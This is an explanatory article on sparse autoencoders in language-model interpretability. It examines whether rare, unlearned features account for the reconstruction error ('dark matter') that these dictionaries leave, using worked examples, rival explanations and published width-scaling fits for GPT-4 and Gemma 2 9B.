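# Rare features as an explanation of what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

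## What sparse autoencoders do and what they leave over

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It approximates each snapshot of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The sum never matches the original exactly, and researchers disagree about what the mismatch consists of. One proposal, the long-tail explanation, attributes most of it to rare features, which are properties of text so specific or uncommon (a particular café, a single memorised passage) that no sparse autoencoder of practical size has directions for them. If this is right, larger or more compute-efficient sparse autoencoders should keep reducing the mismatch. Otherwise, sparse autoencoders of any size may fail to capture some of what the network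 represents.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, x. In the open models that researchers study most, this vector has a few thousand entries. The standard assumption is that the vector is a sum with one term for each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the more strongly the property is present, the further the vector extends in that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the sum as a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength on the token. As Chris Olah of Anthropic's interpretability team acknowledged in Anthropic's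 *Circuits Updates* (2024), this formula combines the claim that features add up with the claim that each one has a single direction. Sparse autoencoders build in both claims, though Olah considered additivity much more fundamental.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model with a few thousand dimensions seems to represent far more properties than that. Elhage and colleagues argued that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A high-dimensional space holds an enormous number of these. The drawback is interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps it. Sparsity limits this interference, because features that are rarely active are rarely active together.

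*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores both, with a positive h read as the first feature and a negative h as the second. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 1%, the error is 0.0002 for sharing and 0.01 for storing one, and sharing gives the lower error for any p below one half.

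Training can find such arrangements on its own. Elhage and colleagues gave networks five features to store in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were dense, and stored more as the features became sparser. But these networks were tiny and used synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

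### The autoencoder and its measures

If activations are sparse sums of directions from a hidden set, it should be possible to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this with a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model. The formulas here follow *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models.

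The autoencoder has m learned units, or latents, and m is its width. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a direction dᵢ in activation space; the full set of directions is the dictionary. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so most latents are off on most tokens. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, plus a constant vector c:

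x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + fₘ(x)‖dₘ‖)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The second penalizes activity, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to match.

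The penalty shrinks activations, which leaves some error even when nothing is missing from the dictionary. Suppose a single feature of strength a is active and a latent of unit length points in exactly the right direction. Minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, so the latent's activation f is too small by λ/2. Later designs avoid this by not penalising the size of activations. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder gives every latent a learned threshold and penalises only the number of active latents.

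Many researchers, including Templeton and colleagues, call latents "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" because researchers still have to establish whether a given unit matches anything in the network.

Two numbers summarise how a dictionary performs. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄. In the form that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use, with E standing for the average over tokens:

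FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 is no better than answering with the mean every time.

For an example, take a layer with two dimensions and four features that point right, left, up and down (two shared number lines at right angles). A dictionary of width 4 has one latent each for right, left and up. Its fourth latent also points up, but with a bias of −5, so that its input never rises above −4. Leave the shrinking effect of the penalty aside, and let four tokens pass through:

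| Activation x | Active latents | Reconstruction x̂ | Error x − x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | right, up | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−2, 1) | left, up | (−2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (2, −1) | right | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (−2, −1) | left | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |

L0 is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. The mean activation is (0, 0) and each activation has squared length 5, so FVU is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. "Down" is an absent feature, meaning the network represents it but the dictionary has no latent for it. The whole error comes from this one absent feature. In the long-tail explanation, error also comes from absent features, but those features are rare and "down" is not.

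FVU can make a dictionary look much better than it is. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take huge values on certain tokens, and these massive activations concentrate most of the variance along one direction. If that direction carries a share w of the variance and the dictionary reproduces it almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance left unexplained is about FVU/(1 − w). Delisle and Tan measured shares from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their dictionaries for the Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Comparing FVUs from two models is therefore not very informative unless w is known for both.

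A dictionary's width can also overstate how many of its latents are in use. The fourth latent in the example is dead, meaning that it never fires over a large sample of tokens. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and found that about 65% of the latents in their widest dictionary were dead, which left some 12 million live ones out of 34 million. This test can count working latents for very rare features as dead. If firings were independent, a latent that fires on average once every 10 million tokens would not fire at all in about 37% of such samples.

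### In what sense the error is noise

The error left over by the dictionary is a fixed function of the activation, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) writes it that way. Given the same text, the network computes the same activation every time, apart from rounding in the hardware, and the trained autoencoder is also a fixed function. The error is therefore unlike noise in a physical measurement, which changes when someone repeats the measurement under the same conditions. Calling the error "noise" means only that the method found no structure in it. The output of a cryptographic hash function looks random by any ordinary statistical test, but anyone who has the function and the input can compute it.

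Some papers use the word "noise" more loosely. Elhage and colleagues use it, in quotation marks, for interference, which is other features picked up along the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues, who trained very wide dictionaries on OpenAI's models in 2024, guessed that part of the error comes from components of the activations with denser structure than sparse features have, such as Gaussian noise. Their guess is about how the values are distributed over many tokens, so it is compatible with the input fully determining each value.

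Engels and colleagues also found that a simple linear map from the activation predicts much of the error in many dictionaries, which is direct evidence that the error has structure. They recount a dispute over how the error affects the network. Gurnee had shown in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction harms a language model's predictions more than a random perturbation of the same length does. If the error pointed in an arbitrary direction, the two should do equal harm. But when Heimersheim and Mendel, and separately Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random perturbation with one along the difference between two real activations, the gap disappeared. The error most likely lies in directions in which real activations also vary and to which the network is sensitive. A sum of rare features would lie in such directions, but many other things might too, so the result does little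 to favour the long-tail explanation over its rivals.

### Olah's note of July 2024

Olah's short note "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", published in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, is the best-known statement of the idea that sparse autoencoders miss a great many rare features. According to the collection's preface, readers should treat its contents like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting, and the note is best read that way.

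Olah begins with a sparse autoencoder that had resolved 13 million features (strictly, latents), some of which corresponded to neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude, the model under study, also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about which streets intersect, but the autoencoder had no features that fine-grained. Olah supposes that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. This suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder had resolved, each correspondingly rarer in the data. Taken at face value, that is more than a billion features. He adds that the same argument works for people, since Claude could identify Chris Olah but the team was a long way from extracting a feature for him.

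Olah then raises a different possibility, that networks contain "memorization features", by which he seems to mean features tied to particular stretches of remembered text. He points to a similar case, the finite-state automata that Bricken and colleagues had described. Such features could be numerous and extremely sparse. He gives no count of them and no example from a large model.

The San Francisco estimate depends on two assumptions that are not defended in the note. The first is that the model has a separate feature for each specific thing it can answer questions about. A network can also pick out a specific thing by combining general features. Templeton and colleagues remark that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City, and a network could plausibly represent an intersection of two streets the same way. The second assumption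 is that one well-documented city is a good guide to everything the model knows. Templeton and colleagues, who included Olah, also thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, but they said they had no estimate of the total. The factor of a hundred is a plausible guess, but nobody had measured it.

Olah calls these unseen features a kind of "dark matter". He uses the term in its original, broader sense, for any matter that astronomers could not observe directly but whose influence they could detect, rather than in its later sense of a specific sort of matter unlike the ordinary kind. He prefers the older sense because he thinks interpretability is about where cosmology was early in the twentieth century. He compares dictionary learning to a telescope. Early instruments showed the brightest stars, which stand for the common and important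 features, and better ones reveal fainter stars, but a large part of the sky may stay dark. Barring significant breakthroughs, he writes, it may be effectively impossible to resolve features rarer than some level. For him, the critical open question is whether variants of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient, which he judges very uncertain but not totally impossible.

Olah writes in the note that rare features may be the vast majority of all features, and that they are less important because they are uncommon. He does not claim that they make up most of the reconstruction error, and their number alone does not imply it. If there were a hundred times as many rare features as features already found, and each fired a hundredth as often, the two groups would fire equally often in total. The rare features' share of the error depends on how steeply frequencies fall off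 and how strongly each feature fires when it is active. Olah discusses neither in the note.

The two ideas have since become linked, partly because they share a name. A few months later, Engels and colleagues adopted the term "dark matter" for the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, whatever its cause. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) stayed closer to Olah's usage and applied the term to rare concepts that general-purpose dictionaries miss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) combined the two senses in the hypothesis that a significant portion of the error arises from linear features the dictionary has not learned. By 2026, Shi and colleagues could list three incompatible measurements that researchers had published under the label, only one of which was a share of activation variance. The long-tail explanation amounts to the claim that Olah's dark matter and that of Engels and colleagues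 are mostly the same thing, which needs its own evidence.

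## What the long-tail explanation predicts

Discussions of rare features often conflate three claims: that many features are absent from the dictionary, that absent features make up most of the reconstruction error, and that no dictionary of practical size could isolate them. The long-tail explanation is the second claim, plus the condition that the absent features are rare. Many features must be absent for it to be true, but that alone is not enough. It also leaves open whether a larger dictionary could capture them.

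### Three separate claims

A dictionary can lack most of a network's features and still have a fairly small error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic activations whose true features were known. When some features fired far more often than others, four designs of sparse autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but a TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

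A feature missing from the dictionary may even add no error. Suppose that activations contain a single feature with direction v, and that the dictionary has no latent along v but has two latents tilted 60 degrees away from it on opposite sides. When both fire with strength a, their components perpendicular to v cancel and they add up to av. Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can reconstruct such a feature perfectly in this way. The latents of one such autoencoder can be almost perpendicular to those of another, so perfect reconstruction is not enough to identify the direction the network uses. This kind of reconstruction needs an extra active latent, which limits how often a sparse autoencoder can use it.

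In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online notes, Bushnaq pointed out that a dictionary with only 10% or 50% of a language model's features might raise the model's cross-entropy loss (the usual measure of how badly it predicts the next token) by just a small fraction of a unit.

Even when absent features account for most of the error, a larger dictionary may be able to learn them. In the earlier example with four features, the whole error came from "down", and one more working latent would have removed it. Similarly, if a network has a million features, a dictionary of 16,000 latents might get most of its error from the features it lacks. Researchers have already trained dictionaries with more than a million latents.

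Whether a dictionary is feasible to train depends on the training data it needs as well as its width. As a rough illustration, suppose a latent forms only after its feature has fired a thousand times. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens then requires a trillion training tokens. If the i-th most common feature has firing frequency 1/i, capturing the first m features takes about 1,000m tokens and m latents. In a standard sparse autoencoder, the compute per token grows in proportion to width, so total compute grows with the square of m, and capturing ten times as many features takes a hundred times as much compute. A more efficient method would reduce the compute needed, as would training text in which the features are more common. The claim that no feasible dictionary could isolate the missing features therefore depends on the method and the dataset.

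### How rarity translates into error

The link between rarity and error is easiest to see when all feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the dictionary perfectly reproduces every feature for which it has a latent. The error on a token is then the sum of the absent features active on that token. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared length of this sum is the sum of the squared strengths. Averaged over tokens:

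E‖x − x̂‖² = sum of pᵢaᵢ² over all absent features i

Here pᵢ is the firing frequency of feature i and aᵢ² is its average squared strength when active. If all features are equally strong, each absent feature contributes in proportion to how often it fires. A feature that fires twice as strongly contributes four times as much.

Real feature directions are only nearly perpendicular, so each pair of features that fire together but are missing from the dictionary adds a term to the error proportional to the overlap between their directions. These terms tend to cancel if the overlaps are random, but if features that occur together also tend to point in similar directions, as related features plausibly do, the error is larger than the formula implies.

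Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use the same reasoning to work out which features a dictionary should learn. In the simplest version of their model, each time a feature fires it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and λ, the sparsity penalty, if it has one. Adding a latent for feature i, which fires with probability pᵢ, therefore lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of width m has one latent for each of the m most common features. Learning a rare feature lowers the loss very little. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that in evaluation, too, average squared error can look good while rare features are poorly reconstructed. It proposes a measure that gives every feature equal weight, but computing it requires knowing the true features.

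The total error from rare features depends on how quickly frequencies fall. The usual assumption is that the i-th most common feature fires with frequency proportional to i to the power of −s, where s is the frequency exponent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic test data, uses this as its default on the grounds that the frequencies of concepts in natural data follow power laws. The features in a network might not follow the same pattern as the concepts in data.

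The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published source. Suppose a network has a billion perpendicular features of equal strength, the i-th most common feature fires on a fraction 1/i of tokens, and a dictionary has a perfect latent for each of the ten million most common features. The average number of features active on a token is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000, or about 21.3. Features in the dictionary account for 16.7 of these and absent features for the other 4.6, so the absent features carry about 22% of the activation's energy (its average squared length).

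If the exponent is 1.3 instead of 1, about 3.9 features are active per token, and 0.02 of these are missing from the dictionary. The missing features carry about 0.5% of the energy. The dictionary lacks the same 990 million features in both cases, but they account for a fifth of the activations when the exponent is 1 and almost nothing when it is 1.3. The table extends the calculation to other widths and to a lower exponent.

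| Frequency exponent | Width 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 94% | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 32% | 22% | 11% |
| 1.3 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

*Share of energy in absent features, for a network with a billion equally strong features.*

An exponent of 0.7 is not far-fetched, since Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 for the latents of two published dictionaries, although the frequencies of latents may differ from those of features. (With p = 1 for the most common feature, this exponent would put well over a thousand features on every token. Scaling all the frequencies down avoids that and leaves the shares unchanged.)

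The results also depend on the other assumptions. A feature that is nearly always on adds little to the variance used in FVU, so measuring the absent features' share by variance instead of energy raises it from 22% to 23% for an exponent of 1, and from 0.5% to 0.8% for an exponent of 1.3. Strength matters much more, because if the absent features fire three times as strongly as the others, their share of the energy rises to 71% and about 4%, respectively.

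### Rival explanations

Engels and colleagues give a simple way to set out the alternatives. They assume only that some of what a network represents takes the form of sparse directions, and that a dictionary learns imperfect versions of the most common ones. The reconstruction error is then a sum of three parts:

x − x̂ = absent features + dense component + introduced error

The dense component is the part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions. It might be the noise-like structure that Gao and colleagues suspected, or information encoded nonlinearly, such as the "onion-like" representations that other researchers found in recurrent networks. A sparse dictionary cannot capture it because that would take too many active latents.

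Introduced error is the difference between the true contributions of the features in the dictionary and the contributions their latents reconstruct. Examples include the shrinkage that a sparsity penalty causes and feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified. As a dictionary grows, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. The general latent can then fail to fire on text about algebra, because the algebra latent also represents mathematics and using one latent is sparser than using two. If the strengths of "mathematics" and "algebra" vary separately, one latent with a fixed direction cannot match both, so some error remains even though both features have latents.

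Feature manifolds may also cause an autoencoder to miss rare features. A network might, for instance, represent the time of the week as a position on a circle, so that Tuesday midnight lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. A few latents can approximate the circle, and adding more can improve the approximation. Michaud and colleagues worry that an autoencoder may keep adding latents to a common manifold instead of learning rarer features. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Such a dictionary would lack many rare features, but not only because they are rare.

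The remaining alternative is that L0 is too small, so the dictionary has the right latents but cannot use enough of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on synthetic data with 50 perpendicular features, 11 of them active on average. A sparse autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, a dictionary built from all the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained autoencoder reached 2.73 by learning latents that mix features which tend to occur together. When L0 is too small, training therefore favours a wrong dictionary over the correct one. In a smaller experiment with five features, they started the autoencoder at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2, and training still moved it away.

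The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it by looking for the L0 at which latents overlap least with activations that should be unrelated to them. In the layers they studied in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, this method suggested an L0 of around 200, and the latents were also most useful for classifying text at about that L0. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not consider their measure perfect, but if it is even roughly right, part of the error in those dictionaries comes from features that the dictionaries could represent.

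In the billion-feature example with an exponent of 1, a dictionary of width ten million has latents for 16.7 of the features active on an average token. If its L0 is 10, it leaves out at least 6.7 of these. It leaves out another 4.6 active features because it has no latents for them. More than half of the error then comes from features that the dictionary has latents for.

These explanations make different predictions. The entries for the dense component and introduced error largely follow the model of Engels and colleagues, in which both stay roughly constant as width grows. The other entries follow from the definitions above.

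| Explanation | Error as width grows | Error as L0 grows | Error token by token | New dictionary trained on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail of rare features | Keeps falling as rarer features gain latents | Falls until L0 covers the features in the dictionary, then stops | Falls on tokens where newly captured features occur, and stays the same elsewhere | Learns specific, rare features that the original dictionary lacked |
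| Dense component | Falls to a floor | Falls gradually, with no clear stopping point | Similar on each token at every width | Leaves a high error and has latents that are hard to interpret |
| Introduced error | Stays level, or rises if absorption increases | Usually falls, and also changes with the encoder or training method | Largest where related features overlap | Leaves a high error and has latents that track known features |
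| Feature manifolds | Falls slowly as more latents cover the same manifold | Falls until the active latents can reach every point on the manifold | Falls a little wherever the manifold is active | Learns finer divisions of familiar subjects |
| L0 too small | Soon stops falling | Falls sharply up to the true L0 | Largest on tokens with many active features | Relearns features that the original dictionary already had |

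Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart because researchers usually compare dictionaries of different widths at about the same L0. Holding L0 fixed can create a floor in the unexplained energy even without a dense component. In the example with 21.3 active features per token, a dictionary with one latent per feature and an L0 of 15 must leave at least 30% of the energy unexplained, however wide it is. A floor is better evidence for a dense component if it persists when L0 rises along with width.

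The long-tail explanation also predicts a strong correlation between the errors of a narrower and a wider dictionary on the same tokens. Widening the example dictionary from one million latents to ten million reduces the average number of absent features on a token from 6.9 to 4.6, and those 4.6 were also absent from the narrower dictionary. If features occur independently, the narrower dictionary's error therefore predicts two thirds of the variation in the wider one's error from token to token. A strong correlation does not by itself favour a dense component. A more informative test is whether widening reduces the error mainly on the tokens where the new latents fire.

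A new dictionary trained on the error could also do badly even if the long-tail explanation is true. Suppose a second dictionary of ten million latents learns the features ranked from ten to twenty million. With an exponent of 1, these make up 15% of the energy in the original error, so the new dictionary leaves 85% unexplained. If it left much less unexplained, that would count against the long-tail explanation, because it would suggest that the error contains common structure.

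### Whether the explanation can be refuted

Someone can attribute any amount of error to still rarer features, and nobody can count the features to check. With an exponent of 1, raising the supposed number of features from a billion to a trillion increases the share of energy beyond the first ten million from 22% to 41%. But if frequencies fall faster, with an exponent of 1.3, and strengths are equal, even an infinite number of rarer features would bring the share to only 0.7%. Independent evidence about the exponent and the strength of rare features would make the explanation much easier to test.

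A more basic objection is that many of the supposed features may not exist. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) accepts that networks represent some things as directions in activation space, but doubts the stronger hypothesis that they represent everything this way. He thinks the belief in vast numbers of undiscovered features relies on the stronger hypothesis. Inferring features from what a model can recall, as Olah did with San Francisco's coffee shops, works only if that hypothesis holds.

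Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith argues that knowledge can be tacit. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found that the move led to better positions on average. The program as a whole then "knows" that the move is better, but no single part has to represent the reason. Smith adds that explicit representations cannot explain everything, because something must still use them. A representation of the rule for moving a knight does not move the knight, and if every use of a rule required another rule, the explanation would never end.

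Smith also questions what researchers learn by finding more latents. A network might represent coloured shapes with six features, three for colour and three for shape. A large dictionary could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. These are also sparser, because each coloured shape needs only one. If L0 is limited to 1, a dictionary of the six true features has to leave out either the colour or the shape, whereas the nine combinations reproduce both. The larger dictionary therefore has less error, even though the smaller one was not missing any features. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for every activation in its training data, a limit that Smith, crediting Leo Gao of OpenAI, calls uninteresting. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

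The best reply is that the long-tail explanation does not need the strong hypothesis. The reconstruction error is a vector present in the activations, so it has to consist of something. Knowledge that exists only in the network's weights adds nothing to the activations, and so nothing to the error. If Claude's knowledge of San Francisco's coffee shops is tacit, Olah's estimate of the number of absent features is too high, but we would still not know what the error is made of. Smith's argument about tacit knowledge therefore weakens the case for many absent features without directly challenging the claim that absent features make up most of the error. His coloured shapes are a bigger problem because they undermine the inference from falling error to newly found features.

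Smith also said in the comments on his essay that the stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features that a wide or well-tuned autoencoder should settle on. At the time, he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since found autoencoders that settle on the true features when L0 is right. However, they built their synthetic data from perpendicular directions, so their result does not show that real networks have such features.

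In another of Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah favored additivity over single directions, which leaves room for features with more than one dimension. These features must still add together, and each must become more intense by scaling up without changing direction. A circle meets these conditions if each point on it lies on its own ray from the origin. This answers the objection that some known features are circular, but Olah acknowledged that counting every ray as a feature would give an infinite set. A proponent of the long-tail explanation who counted this way could always claim that more features were missing. The explanation is therefore testable only if a manifold such as a circle counts as one feature, and the error from approximating it badly doesn't count as evidence for rare features.

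A proponent should also agree in advance that certain results would count against the explanation:

- FVU levels off well above zero when width, L0 and the amount of training data all increase together.
- The known features that a dictionary lacks are no rarer than the ones it has.
- Most of the latents gained by widening a dictionary only subdivide or combine what the narrower dictionary already represented.
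- Widening a dictionary reduces the error by similar amounts on all tokens, including those on which no new latent fires.
- Training on text in which the supposedly missing features are common does not reduce the error on that text.

The levelling off of FVU is the easiest of these to explain away, because someone can always predict that it will fall again at a greater width. A proponent should therefore name a width by which it should have fallen further. It would be much harder to explain away the error not falling when a dictionary is trained on specialised text. Such training makes the features more frequent without changing the network, so the error should fall if rarity keeps a dictionary from learning them.

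## Extrapolating the error to larger dictionaries

The most common test of the long-tail explanation is a width curve. Researchers train several dictionaries of different widths on the same activations, plot FVU against width, and fit a curve through the points. The curve should keep falling towards zero if the error comes from a long tail of rare features, and level off above zero if it comes from a dense component. The argument always depends on extending the curve well past the widest dictionary anyone has trained.

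### The curve that rare features should produce

The usual formula for the curve is

FVU = B + A · m^(−α)

where m is the width, B is the floor, α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks and A sets its size.

Rare features can produce the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary widens. The earlier calculation assumed perpendicular, equally strong features and perfect latents for the m most common ones. Under those assumptions, the error is proportional to the sum of the missing features' firing frequencies. If the frequency exponent s is above 1 and the tail is very long, that sum is roughly proportional to m^(−(s−1)), so α = s − 1. Michaud and colleagues derive the same result and write the frequency exponent as 1 + α. If s is 1.3, for example, each fourfold widening of the dictionary removes about a third of the error above the floor.

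When s is 1, each fourfold increase in dictionary width captures the same number of additional active features (about 1.4 per token in the earlier billion-feature example), so the error falls in equal steps until the dictionary has captured every feature. When s is below 1, the steps get larger as the dictionary widens. The error has no floor above zero in any of these cases.

However, a falling error curve does not prove that a dictionary is finding rare features. Michaud and colleagues show that if the error on each feature manifold falls as n^(−β) when n latents cover it, and β is smaller than α, the total error falls as m^(−β) while the number of features found grows more slowly than the width. They measured β at about 0.05 for autoencoders trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when they also varied the distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic,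 the autoencoders used only about two latents per dimension and then stopped improving. They regard this as probably the best argument that manifolds do not take up most latents in practice.

### OpenAI's scaling law

The best-known width curve comes from *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which OpenAI first released in 2024 (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they used activations from five sixths of the way through the network, in passages of 64 tokens. They scaled every activation to length 1 and divided the error by the error from always predicting the mean, so their measure is close to FVU.

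For GPT-4, they fitted one formula to width m and sparsity k, which is the L0 of a TopK autoencoder:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and shrinks faster when k is larger. The second does not contain m at all, so it is the floor. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| L0 | α | Error at 32,768 latents | Error at 16.8 million latents | Floor |
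|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The column for 16.8 million latents is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues did train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its latents were dead. But they lacked the compute to train it until its error stopped improving, so they could not include it in the series of fully trained dictionaries.

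Gao and colleagues found that including an error floor made their fits substantially better. This surprised them, because a wide enough dictionary could in principle have a latent for every possible activation and leave no error, and they looked for a reason. That possibility has little practical relevance. By a rough geometric estimate, reducing the error to 10% this way for vectors pointing in arbitrary directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 9B's activations, would take more than 10^1,700 latents.

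They hypothesize that activations contain a spectrum of components with different amounts of structure, and that error in the less structured ones falls more slowly. To test the extreme case, they trained autoencoders with an L0 of 32 on pure Gaussian noice in 768 dimensions. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which also have 768 dimensions. Halving the error requires a dictionary about 14 times as wide at an exponent of 0.26, and about 34 million times as wide at 0.04. A noise-like component would therefore look like a floor over any range of widths that researchers can test. The experiment shows that such a component could cause the flattening, but they did not look for one in GPT-4's activations, and they say that they don't fully understand the floor.

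A second fit in the same paper shows how uncertain the floor's height is. Gao and colleagues also plotted error against training compute, without training each dictionary to convergence, and that curve levels off at 0.09. Unlimited compute would allow unlimited width and training, so at a given L0 the two curves should level off at the same error. But the formula above gives a floor of 0.09 only at an L0 of about 360,000, far outside the range where the formula holds, so at least one of the extrapolations must be badly wrong.

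Another limitation, which *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out, is that Gao and colleagues established the law at a single layer. They did find that error in GPT-2 small rises with depth and then drops at the last layers, so there is little reason to expect the same floor at every layer.

### The fit for Gemma 2 9B

Engels and colleagues made a similar fit using Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. They studied layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model because it was one of the layers with the most dictionaries to compare. At each width, they chose the dictionary with an L0 closest to 60. They measured the error on about 247,000 tokens of varied text, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Their curve is

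FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

| Width | Fitted FVU | Fall from the width above | Share of the error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | – | 40% |
| 65,536 | 0.267 | 0.044 | 30% |
| 262,144 | 0.238 | 0.029 | 22% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.018 | 15% |

On this fit, a dictionary of a million latents leaves 21.9% of the variance unexplained, and unlimited width would reduce that only to 18.6%. Adding latents beyond a million could therefore remove at most 15% of the remaining error. If the fit is right and the 18.6% floor is not an artifact of how the comparison was made, the long-tail explanation is false for this layer.

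The steps also shrink much faster than a frequency exponent of 1 predicts, each being about 64% of the one before. If every step had matched the first, 0.044, FVU would have reached 0.178 at a million latents. If the steps stopped shrinking at a million latents, and each later fourfold widening removed another 0.018, FVU would reach zero after about 12 more widenings, at around 15 trillion latents. A proponent who keeps the exponent at 1 therefore has to assume that this one layer has trillions of features, or that the rare ones are unusually strong.

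If the shrinking part of the curve is due to a long tail of rare features, it implies a frequency exponent of about 1.32. This is close to the 1.3 in the earlier calculation, where almost all the energy lay in features that a dictionary of practical size could learn. But it conflicts with the slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 that Michaud and colleagues measured between the 100th and the 10,000th most common latent of two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They take these slopes to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their own formula the slope is 1 + α, which would make α negative. If latents matched features one to one and these slopes continued, each widening of the dictionary would remove more error than the last.

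Several things could explain the conflict. Latents may not match features, as Michaud and colleagues stress, and the frequencies may fall more steeply beyond the 10,000th latent. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of their latents' firing frequencies roughly follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, frequencies fall ever more steeply towards the rare end, rather than with the constant exponent of a power law. If features behave the same way, the rarest of them contribute even less than a power law suggests. But a dictionary's latents are a poor guide to the features it lacks, which this measurement doesn't cover.

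Michaud and colleagues also estimate α from the training of language models, though they call this estimate highly speculative. If a language model's loss falls with its size because larger models learn rarer features, the published exponents for that fall, 0.07 and 0.34, would also be values of α. The larger value is close to the Gemma fit. With the smaller one, the error would fall so slowly as the dictionary grows that it could be mistaken for a floor.

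### Few points and slow tails

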